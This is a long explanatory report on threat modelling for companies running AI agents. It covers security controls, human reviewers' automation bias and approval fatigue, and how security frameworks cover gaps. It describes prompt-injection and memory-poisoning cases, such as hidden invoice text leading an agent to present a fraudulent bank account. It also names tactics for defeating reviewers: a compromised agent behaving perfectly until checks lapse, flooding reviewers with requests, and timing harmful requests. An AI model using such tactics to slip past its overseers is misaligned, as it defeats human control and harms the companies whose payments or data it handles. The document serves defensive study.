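In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and research organisations ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among AI security priorities. However, permissions address only some of the threats above, and each related control works at a different point.

Giving each agent a separate identity helps prevent impersonation. If every agent has its own key and refuses messages from agents not on the company's register, an outsider cannot simply claim to be the planner. The company can also cut off one agent without stopping the rest, and its logs show which agent did what. Separate identities would not have prevented the attack on the procurement agent, because the payments came from the genuine agent. They also would not have stopped the poisoned documents, which real colleagues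 had shared.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage a bad instruction can cause. A procurement agent that can prepare payments but not approve them is much less useful to an attacker. The control also helps when there is no attacker. For example, an agent responsible for uptime cannot turn off updates if it has no access to update settings. David C endorses a stricter rule under which a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent would then lose its access to payments while reading a vendor's email.

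The stricter rule prevents a single agent from doing some jobs, such as paying an invoice, because it has to read the invoice first. The company could split the work between a reader and a payer, but that creates a handoff, and Wang and Mannby showed how much a handoff can lose. The reader could be allowed to pass on only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount. An ordinary program can then compare these with the contract and the vendor's registered account before the payer sends any money. This would block hidden instructions, though a forged invoice with plausible details could still get through.

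Per-action authorisation checks permission each time an agent tries to act. It interrupts attacks that rely on an old approval, as in the customer support example. It can also stop privileges from growing through delegation, provided the check considers who made the original request as well as which agent is carrying it out. The update agent would then have refused to delete the firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that delegated rights should expire and that the system should record who granted them. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and every check takes time. Even good rules won't stop a permitted action that is based on false information, such as emailing the directors a report with the wrong total.

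Isolation interrupts the spread from one agent to the next. In the agencies' example, separating support from billing would have kept the attacker away from refunds. But the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* already had private memories and no direct contact, and the attack still reached them through documents. Isolation therefore also has to cover shared files, memory and outside connections. A list of approved websites would have blocked the attacker's service. The assistants would then have had to copy the attack themselves, and their copies lost detail at each transfer. Screening each memory before the assistant saved it also helped. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, although it wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

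None of these four controls checks whether a message is true. Xie and colleagues built a separate layer that divides each message into individual claims, compares them with facts it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory claims back for correction. Depending on how strictly it checked, an average of 89% to 94% of runs ended without the planted error, compared with 32% when the agents only reviewed their own work. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens for each safe result, over four times as many as self-review. When the researchers kept the checks but stopped the layer from blocking messages, only about 3% of runs avoided the error, hardly better than with no defence.

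## When does staff reliance on AI become a security threat?

Staff reliance on AI becomes a security threat when a company depends on a person to prevent serious harm by approving an agent's actions or checking its output, and that person is unlikely to do this well. Companies often add this check in case other controls fail, and the law sometimes requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A threat model then lists the person as a control.

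Over-reliance means checking AI output too little for its error rate and the stakes. A sales director who closes a branch without checking the sales total in the assistant's weekly report is probably over-relying on it, but skipping a spelling check would be fine. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the director might believe a report that sales are down even after the branch manager says they are up. Another cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's care as requests for approval pile up. A clerk who approves the assistant's emails might read the first ten closely but approve the eightieth without reading it.

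The cause affects the remedy. Sending fewer requests would help the clerk but not the director, who reads only one report a week. More evidence might not help the director either, since they already had some and ignored it.

### Honest mistakes and planned ones

Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat covers accidents, so it includes the honest mistake of a director who trusts a wrong total. One could object that such mistakes are a problem for managers and not for a threat model, but there are also two practical reasons to include them.

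Attackers can plan on lapses in human review. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, using an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. An attacker who expects similar results can treat the reviewer as a minor obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues describe attackers who time dangerous requests for busy periods, when reviewers approve without looking. If a system carries out requests that nobody answers within two hours, an attacker can also submit one on a Friday evening.

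The harm also needs a control even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why its coding agent might do something dangerous: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, it misjudges what an action will affect, someone has planted instructions in its input, or it has a harmful goal of its own. The defence in all four cases is to block the action. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A reviewer needs to stop that deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it.

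The objection still has some force when a team estimates risk. Attackers seek out the weakest reviewer or the busiest hour, so reviewers who catch most accidental errors may catch far fewer deliberate ones.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

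Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. This gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done without AI.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* calls the uncritical adoption of AI output "cognitive surrender". In its experiments, people working without AI answered about 46% of questions correctly, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Accuracy rose to 71% with correct AI advice and fell to about 31% with wrong advice, so wrong advice was worse than none. In one experiment with 359 people, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants followed correct advice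 92.7% of the time and still followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An attacker could use the same approach by making a compromised agent behave perfectly until its reviewers stop checking.

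*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less deference. It compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with a public sample of 1,592. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in only 9% of trials, and the cadets were even less susceptible. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The 9% and the 79.8% are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and ways of counting, but they suggest that no single figure for automation bias would suit every company.

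How often staff correct an AI system's mistakes depends partly on how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Code that developers check and actions they don't

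A programmer who works with a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and found that developers who were careful with the code were often not as careful with the actions.

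About half of the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were most likely to skip close review for access to the internet or other outside services (36% did so often) and least likely to skip it for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

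Just over half of the developers had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had few records to examine after an incident.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

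The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative. The survey also cannot show whether any of the approved actions caused harm.

### What a high approval rate proves

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

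The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer who refused those 10, along with 20 harmless but unwanted requests, would have an approval rate of 97%. So would a reviewer who refused 30 harmless requests and approved all 10 harmful ones. The rate alone would show that harmful actions were getting through only if more than 3% of requests were harmful, since users refused only 3%.

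A rising approval rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, and might still miss a dangerous step.

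Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, so that it could measure how often people catch a request known to be harmful. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. They caught the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

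These figures are much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97%, but they may not apply to every workplace. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous request. If it did not, hasty testers getting through more requests could explain some of the decline. The company published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

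Many permission requests never reach a person. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the system had approved the action automatically, often because the user had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

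### How many harmful actions get through

A simple formula shows why detection rates matter more than approval rates:

harmful actions that pass = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate is the share of actions that are harmful, and the detection rate is the share of those that reviewers stop. If 1% of 1,000 daily actions are harmful and reviewers stop 60% of those 10, four get through. The table shows what happens when the company expands its use of agents. All numbers are illustrative.

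| Actions per day | Error rate | Detection rate | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 60% | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 20% | 40 |

The volume rises fivefold, but the number of harmful actions that pass can rise tenfold because detection is likely to fall too, partly because reviewers have less time for each request. A reviewer who handles 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. With 5,000 requests, the reviewer has less than six. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested several approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the best screen. At that pace, 5,000 decisions would take about 46 hours.

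The formula treats harmful actions as accidental, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 60% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The company can reduce this risk by suspending the agent as soon as a reviewer catches one harmful request, rather than only refusing that request.

The formula also gives a misspelt email the same weight as a fraudulent payment. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends ranking threats by their impact, and using their likelihood only to decide how to respond. A company would then apply the formula separately to payments, deletions and other serious actions, and might conclude that even one a month is too many.

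### The reviewer as part of the diagram

If reviewers protect a system, attackers have a reason to target them. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) built a threat model around this idea in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. The team came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg.

Ditz and colleagues draw the reviewers as a process, rather than as the rectangle normally used for people outside the design, because the reviewers play an active part in the system. The AI system and the reviewers' software are also processes, while the users, the organisation's management and an outside advisory board are rectangles. Most arrows begin or end at the reviewers, who receive information from every other part of the diagram.

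The diagram has five privilege boundaries, which separate:

- users from the AI system
- users from reviewers
- the AI system from reviewers
- reviewers from management
- reviewers from the advisory board

Reviewers have more privileges than the AI system because they can correct it or shut it down, so anything it sends them crosses into a more privileged part of the system, as strangers' issue titles did at Cline. An agent that persuades a reviewer to approve a payment makes the reviewer a confused deputy. Reviewers should therefore treat an agent's explanation of its request as untrusted input.

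The researchers then apply STRIDE to the diagram. Besides data and passwords, their list of assets includes four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). An overseer must understand the system and the effects of intervening, be in control of their own actions, have the power to intervene, and have the right intentions. All four are necessary, so an attacker needs to undermine only one to make the overseer ineffective.

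Suppose a clerk at the sales company approves payments that a procurement agent prepares. Here is how an attacker could undermine each condition.

**Knowledge.** Ditz and colleagues warn that prompt injection can change an AI system's behaviour while its reviewers still think they understand it. An attacker could hide text in an invoice that tells the agent to describe a new bank account as "the supplier's updated account". If the approval screen repeats that description, the clerk has no reason to refuse the payment. As a defence, an ordinary program could take the account number from the payment order, compare it with the supplier register and show the clerk any difference.

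**Self-control.** An attacker could pose as the IT department in an email, trick the clerk into revealing a password, and then approve payments in the clerk's name. Ditz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control because the system records the attacker's actions as the clerk's. They recommend training staff to recognise such emails. A login that also requires a physical key would protect the company when the training fails.

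Approval fatigue is a more natural example of lost self-control, and an attacker can cause it by making an agent flood reviewers with requests. Ditz and colleagues mention fatigue as a problem for oversight, but their section on denial of service covers attacks on the AI system and the reviewers' software and network, not on the reviewers' attention. A company can add this threat to its threat model and make the agent pause when it reaches an hourly limit on requests.

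**Power to intervene.** An attacker could overload the clerk's network connection so that the clerk sees a suspicious payment but cannot stop it. If the system treats silence as consent, the payment goes through. Nguyen and colleagues recommend treating an unanswered request as refused instead. The clerk should also have a second way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the same network, such as a phone call to the bank.

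**Right intentions.** An attacker could bribe the clerk to approve false invoices and then delete the records. Ditz and colleagues recommend anti-bribery training and rules for disclosing conflicts of interest. The company could also require a second person to approve large payments, so that the attacker would have to corrupt two people. Keeping the log where the clerk cannot edit it would preserve the evidence.

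Staff can also have the wrong intentions without being bribed. In the researchers' main example, doctors at an eye clinic use AI to interpret retinal scans and also oversee it. A doctor who reports that the AI was wrong may have to admit to a misdiagnosis. The researchers recommend dividing the oversight among several parties.

A software review could easily miss another weakness at the eye clinic. Patients sometimes wait alone in a room with the computer that doctors use to check the AI's results, so an attacker posing as a patient could plug in a device that types malicious commands. The clinic could block unknown devices and tell staff not to leave patients alone with the equipment.

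Ditz and colleagues call their list of threats a starting point. They have not tested it on a working system or estimated how likely each attack is.

### Fewer and better requests

Hossain and colleagues studied a problem that conventional approval requests can hide. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Partway through the task, a hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

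The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
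| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The rearranged screen may have helped further, but after adjustment the plausible effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

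In a study where half the requests were harmful, even the best screen let through about a quarter of the harmful ones. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request may well do worse. The better screens took about twice as long as the simplest one, so a company with thousands of requests a day could not use them for every request.

The number of approval requests therefore has to fall. An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, and the rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people consider plans more carefully than single steps. But a user who approves a plan at the start cannot foresee an instruction that the agent later picks up from a web page. Another common method is to let users choose "always allow" for a type of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this reduces fatigue by silently expanding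 what the agent can do unchecked.

A company can also let software handle most requests and send only the riskiest to a person. Suppose a filter selects 500 of the 5,000 daily actions, and these contain 40 of the 50 harmful ones. If reviewers, with fewer actions to check, now catch 60% of those 40, they stop 24. The other 26 get through, 16 because reviewers missed them and 10 because the filter never sent them to a reviewer. That is still fewer than the 40 that got through when tired reviewers saw everything.

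Anthropic's automatic check, a filter of this kind, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they missed nearly all the commands that the check missed. In an earlier test on real work by Anthropic's staff, the check missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had wanted, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

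### Independent evidence

A reviewer who has only the agent's account of its work cannot tell whether that account is true. Hossain and colleagues built a separate monitor that records which files the agent reads, changes and sends, without relying on the agent's descriptions. When the monitor itself could block actions, harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The monitor did less well when parts of the record were missing, which is likely in companies whose tools don't log everything they do.

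A second opinion can help where no such record exists. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, similar in design to the trial in Pakistan. Half saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgments. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 14. Because that group received both aids, the trial cannot show which one helped. The ratings would also mislead a reviewer if all three models made the same mistake.

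How a warning is presented also matters. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, apparently because they saw the warnings as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and make the claim easy to check. In the payment example, the clerk should see the supplier's registered account next to the requested one, without opening another program.

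### Rotation, planted tests and training

Anthropic's figures suggest that rotating reviewers through short shifts to limit fatigue would achieve little by itself. If a reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests when fresh and 5% when tired, fresh reviewers would still let 83% through, compared with 95% for tired ones. Rotation could help more in a job where fresh reviewers catch most problems. It also makes it harder for an attacker to bribe or study a particular reviewer. However, a reviewer who takes over mid-task may not know about the earlier steps that make a request dangerous.

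The company can estimate how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting tests. Following Anthropic's method, it could occasionally replace a real request with one that looks harmful but does nothing if approved. It needs a fair number of tests for a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The tests should resemble subtle attacks as well as obvious ones, or the company will learn only how well its staff spot obvious ones.

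The company must also measure how many legitimate requests reviewers refuse. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and staff who fear punishment for a missed test might do that. Planted tests may also keep reviewers alert by making harmful requests less rare, although Anthropic's study could not test this because it used only one per session.

The evidence that training helps is weak. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people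 had used agents, but this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

Practice may work better than instruction. Li and colleagues let people experience an attack by a compromised agent, and over 90% of those who recognised the risk said they would be more cautious in future. However, self-reports were a poor guide to behaviour in the same study, where 75.3% of people felt confident that they could spot AI risks but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A company that trains its reviewers this way can use planted tests some weeks later to check whether they catch more.

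## What do existing security frameworks say about each gap?

Governments, industry groups and research bodies have published methods, threat catalogues and sets of controls that a company can use as a starting point for its own list of AI threats. These frameworks differ in how well they cover the four areas that a review of the model alone tends to miss: training data, third-party components, interacting agents and staff over-reliance. Nearly all cover the first two to some extent. Fewer deal with agents that affect one another, and very few treat a tired or trusting reviewer as a weakness in its own right.

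The frameworks are also different kinds of document. A catalogue of attacks can reasonably leave out honest mistakes, but that omission is harder to justify in a guide for companies that run agents.

### What kind of document each framework is

STRIDE is a set of prompts for finding threats. It doesn't describe attacks or rank threats. Someone who already knows about data poisoning can file it under tampering, but nobody would learn about poisoning from the category name alone. Several AI versions are meant to close that gap. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI (2021) applies the six security properties to the things a machine learning team handles, such as raw data, labels and the trained model. ASTRIDE (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. STRIDE-LM adds lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised part of a system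 to reach the next.

ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. The November 2025 version has 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI.

The entries can be very specific. One technique, reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, concerns datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and puts poisoned examples in place of the original pages. A team working only from the word "tampering" might never think of this.

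ATLAS began with attacks on models and has since expanded to cover agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques, which appeared in October 2025. A February 2026 update added more, including one in which an attacker publishes a poisoned agent tool. That month MITRE (2026) also mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In an attack tree, a chokepoint would be a step shared by several branches, so blocking it would block them all.

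MITRE has also started turning the catalogue into scripts that let defenders imitate attacks on their own systems, according to a May progress report (MITRE, 2026). The first scenarios were prompt injections against company chatbots, which are much simpler than a group of agents.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August, and it is the first to check experts' votes against recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

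The order still depends heavily on the vote, so the ranks are better read as informed opinion than as measured frequency. Prompt injection stayed in first place, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection, or if the databases filed such attacks under their consequences. The Cline attack, for example, probably began with an injected instruction but could easily count as a supply-chain compromise.

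OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the new LLM list explains that it is for a model that serves as a component of an application, while the agentic list is for a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The sales company would need both, because its assistant drafts a report and then emails it.

MAESTRO is a map of an agent system. Ken Huang introduced it in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It has seven layers:

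1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. agent ecosystem

An analyst looks for threats in each layer and then asks how a problem in one could spread to another. In the sales company, the downloaded model belongs in layer 1, the sales files in layer 2, the software that runs the assistant's tools in layer 3, and a supplier's agent in layer 7.

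NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on governance, organised into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It lists results an organisation should achieve, such as having a policy for risks from third-party software and data, but doesn't explain how attacks work. A companion profile for generative AI (2024) adds twelve risks. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in 2025, defines terms such as "backdoor poisoning" so that different teams use them the same way.

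The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile (December 2025) sorts AI security tasks under the headings of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use. In 2025, NIST also set out a plan to adapt its large catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and multi-agent systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries wrote guidance for organisations that build, sell and run agents. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which makes this the most cautious of these documents. Many companies that already let agents write and release code would not meet this standard.

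### Where each gap is covered

The table gives the closest entry in each framework. "Partial" means the entry covers only some of the threats in that gap. The table also includes the EU AI Act, a law that applies to some of these systems, for comparison.

| Framework | Training data | Third-party components | Interacting agents | Staff over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering | Spoofing and tampering | Partial: spoofing and tampering with messages | No entry |
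| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data; Publish Poisoned Datasets | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Partial: AI Agent Context Poisoning | Partial: LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 Supply Chain | Partial: LLM03 Excessive Agency | Partial: LLM07 Misinformation |
| OWASP agentic list | Partial: ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
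| MAESTRO | Layers 1 and 2 | Mainly layers 3 and 7 | Layer 7 | No layer |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Information Security | Govern 6; Value Chain and Component Integration | No specific entry | Map 3.5; Human-AI Configuration |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Poisoning attacks | Supply chain attacks | Partial: attacks on agents through their input | No entry |
| Five-country guidance | Partial: a brief mention of data poisoning | Third-party components | Structural risks | Partial: human approval, but not automation bias |
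| EU AI Act | Article 15 | Articles 15 and 25 | Partial: Article 15, on errors from other systems | Article 14 |

Existing frameworks cover training data most consistently, but their definitions of poisoning differ in which attacks they include. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, a page from the previous edition that also summarises the other nine entries, describes poisoning as the manipulation of data for pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding. (An embedding is a list of numbers that helps a search program find related text.) Read strictly, this excludes the attack by Zeng and colleagues, who edited a few neurons without changing any data. The poisoning entry's title, "Data and Model Poisoning", is broad enough to include it. ASI06 in the agentic list covers a different problem, false information that enters an agent's memory or documents after training.

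OWASP's two lists divide third-party component risks between them fairly well. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the agentic list, defines ASI04 in terms of tools, prompts, models and outside agents that spread malicious behaviour while the system is running. This definition fits the WhatsApp attack, in which a tool's description changed after approval. The malicious LiteLLM release fits better under the LLM list's supply-chain entry.

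The theft of Vercel's data is harder to place in either list, because Vercel's own agents did not load anything from Context.ai. An employee had given an outside service access to a work account. NIST's governance framework is much vaguer about attacks, but it would have been more useful here. A company that followed it would have needed a policy on third parties, and someone writing that policy might have asked which outside services staff could connect to work accounts.

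For interacting agents, the agentic list separates attacks on messages (ASI07) from the spread of a fault (ASI08). In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI07, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a genuine agent's description, and other agents start sending it instructions. ASI08 does not require an attacker. For example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, the agents that rely on it accept the alarm, and together they shut down a healthy network. ATLAS would cover the fake agent more readily than the false alarm, because it catalogues what adversaries do.

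None of these entries is named for the danger of two agents having permissions that are safe separately but not together, such as reading customer records and emailing outsiders. MAESTRO's ecosystem layer comes closest. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that a call that looks harmless alone can become part of an attack once a model combines it with other tools and memory. But a layer only gives analysts a place to look, and they still have to list the combinations themselves.

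The agencies' guidance describes well how errors spread, but the same errors could defeat a control it recommends. It suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes decisions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Xie and colleagues found that a planted error could reach every agent in a team, in which case several approvals would give little more protection than one. The control makes more sense if the approving agents have separate sources of information.

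The entries in the agentic list also differ in how much evidence supports them. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present all ten as lessons from experience and name an incident or demonstrated attack for six. They cite an exploit of a GitHub tool for supply chains, but give no example for communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust, or identity and privilege abuse. Examples may well exist, but from the launch post alone, a company has less reason to believe the entries on agents and people than the one on suppliers.

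Some frameworks also share contributors, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The agentic list's review board included Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST's attack taxonomy, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, the company that helped add agents to ATLAS. This overlap probably makes the terms more consistent, but a threat that the same circle of experts overlooked could be missing from all the frameworks.

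OWASP has been making the frameworks easier to use together. An appendix to the August edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks and lists the version of each, so a company can tell when a mapping is out of date. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a wider "crosswalk" between its own guidance and established security, risk and compliance frameworks. A crosswalk saves a team from recording the same threat under four names, but it can't fill a gap that exists in all the frameworks.

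### How over-reliance lost its own entry

OWASP once listed over-reliance as a separate risk. *LLM09: Overreliance*, from the 2023–24 edition, covers people or systems that trust a model's false output without checking it. One of its examples is slopsquatting, in which a developer installs malware published under a package name that a model invented.

Even then, most of the suggested remedies applied to the output rather than the person. They included comparing several answers, fine-tuning the model and checking claims automatically. The page also recommended splitting complex tasks among agents to reduce false statements, but Wang and Mannby's later experiments showed that this can backfire if the agent that reads the evidence is easier to fool than the one that makes the decision.

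The 2025 edition replaced the entry with "Misinformation", meaning false or misleading output that seems credible. It describes over-reliance as "a related issue" that makes the harm worse, and still recommends human review and training reviewers not to over-rely on AI. It also says that a company can suffer harm without an attacker, such as when a medical chatbot's bad advice leads to a lawsuit.

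The 2026 edition widened the entry again. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the entry now defines misinformation as output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

| Edition | Entry | Role of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | LLM09 Overreliance | The risk itself |
| 2025 | LLM09 Misinformation | A related issue that worsens the harm |
| 2026 | LLM07 Misinformation | One of several ways in which false output causes harm |

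The change makes sense because a team using the old title might have left out cases where one agent passes a wrong customer number straight to another. No person relies on the number in such a case, but the harm is the same.

The incidents also suggest that the experts had underrated the problem. They placed misinformation near the bottom in their vote, while the incident record placed it near the top, which Invicti calls the widest gap on the list. The weighting explains why it moved up only two places. Suppose that it came ninth in the vote and first in the incidents, and that OWASP simply averaged the ranks:

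0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7

This happens to match its new place, but OWASP must have used a different calculation or also relied on other judgments. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its average would be at least 3.5. It would probably have lost first place to sensitive information disclosure, which ranked high on both.

The new title's focus on misinformation still has a drawback, because people can rely too much on an agent even when all its statements are true. In Anthropic's study, testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though each was on the screen and nobody had misinformed them. A company that works through the LLM list might file this case under excessive agency, which includes giving an agent too much autonomy. It would then restrict the agent, which is sensible, but it might never check how well its reviewers read the commands.

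Part of the old entry reappears in the agentic list as ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos defines it as attackers exploiting people's excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. In the example, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe, saying it has verified the policy requirements. But a poisoned memory has influenced that check, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment.

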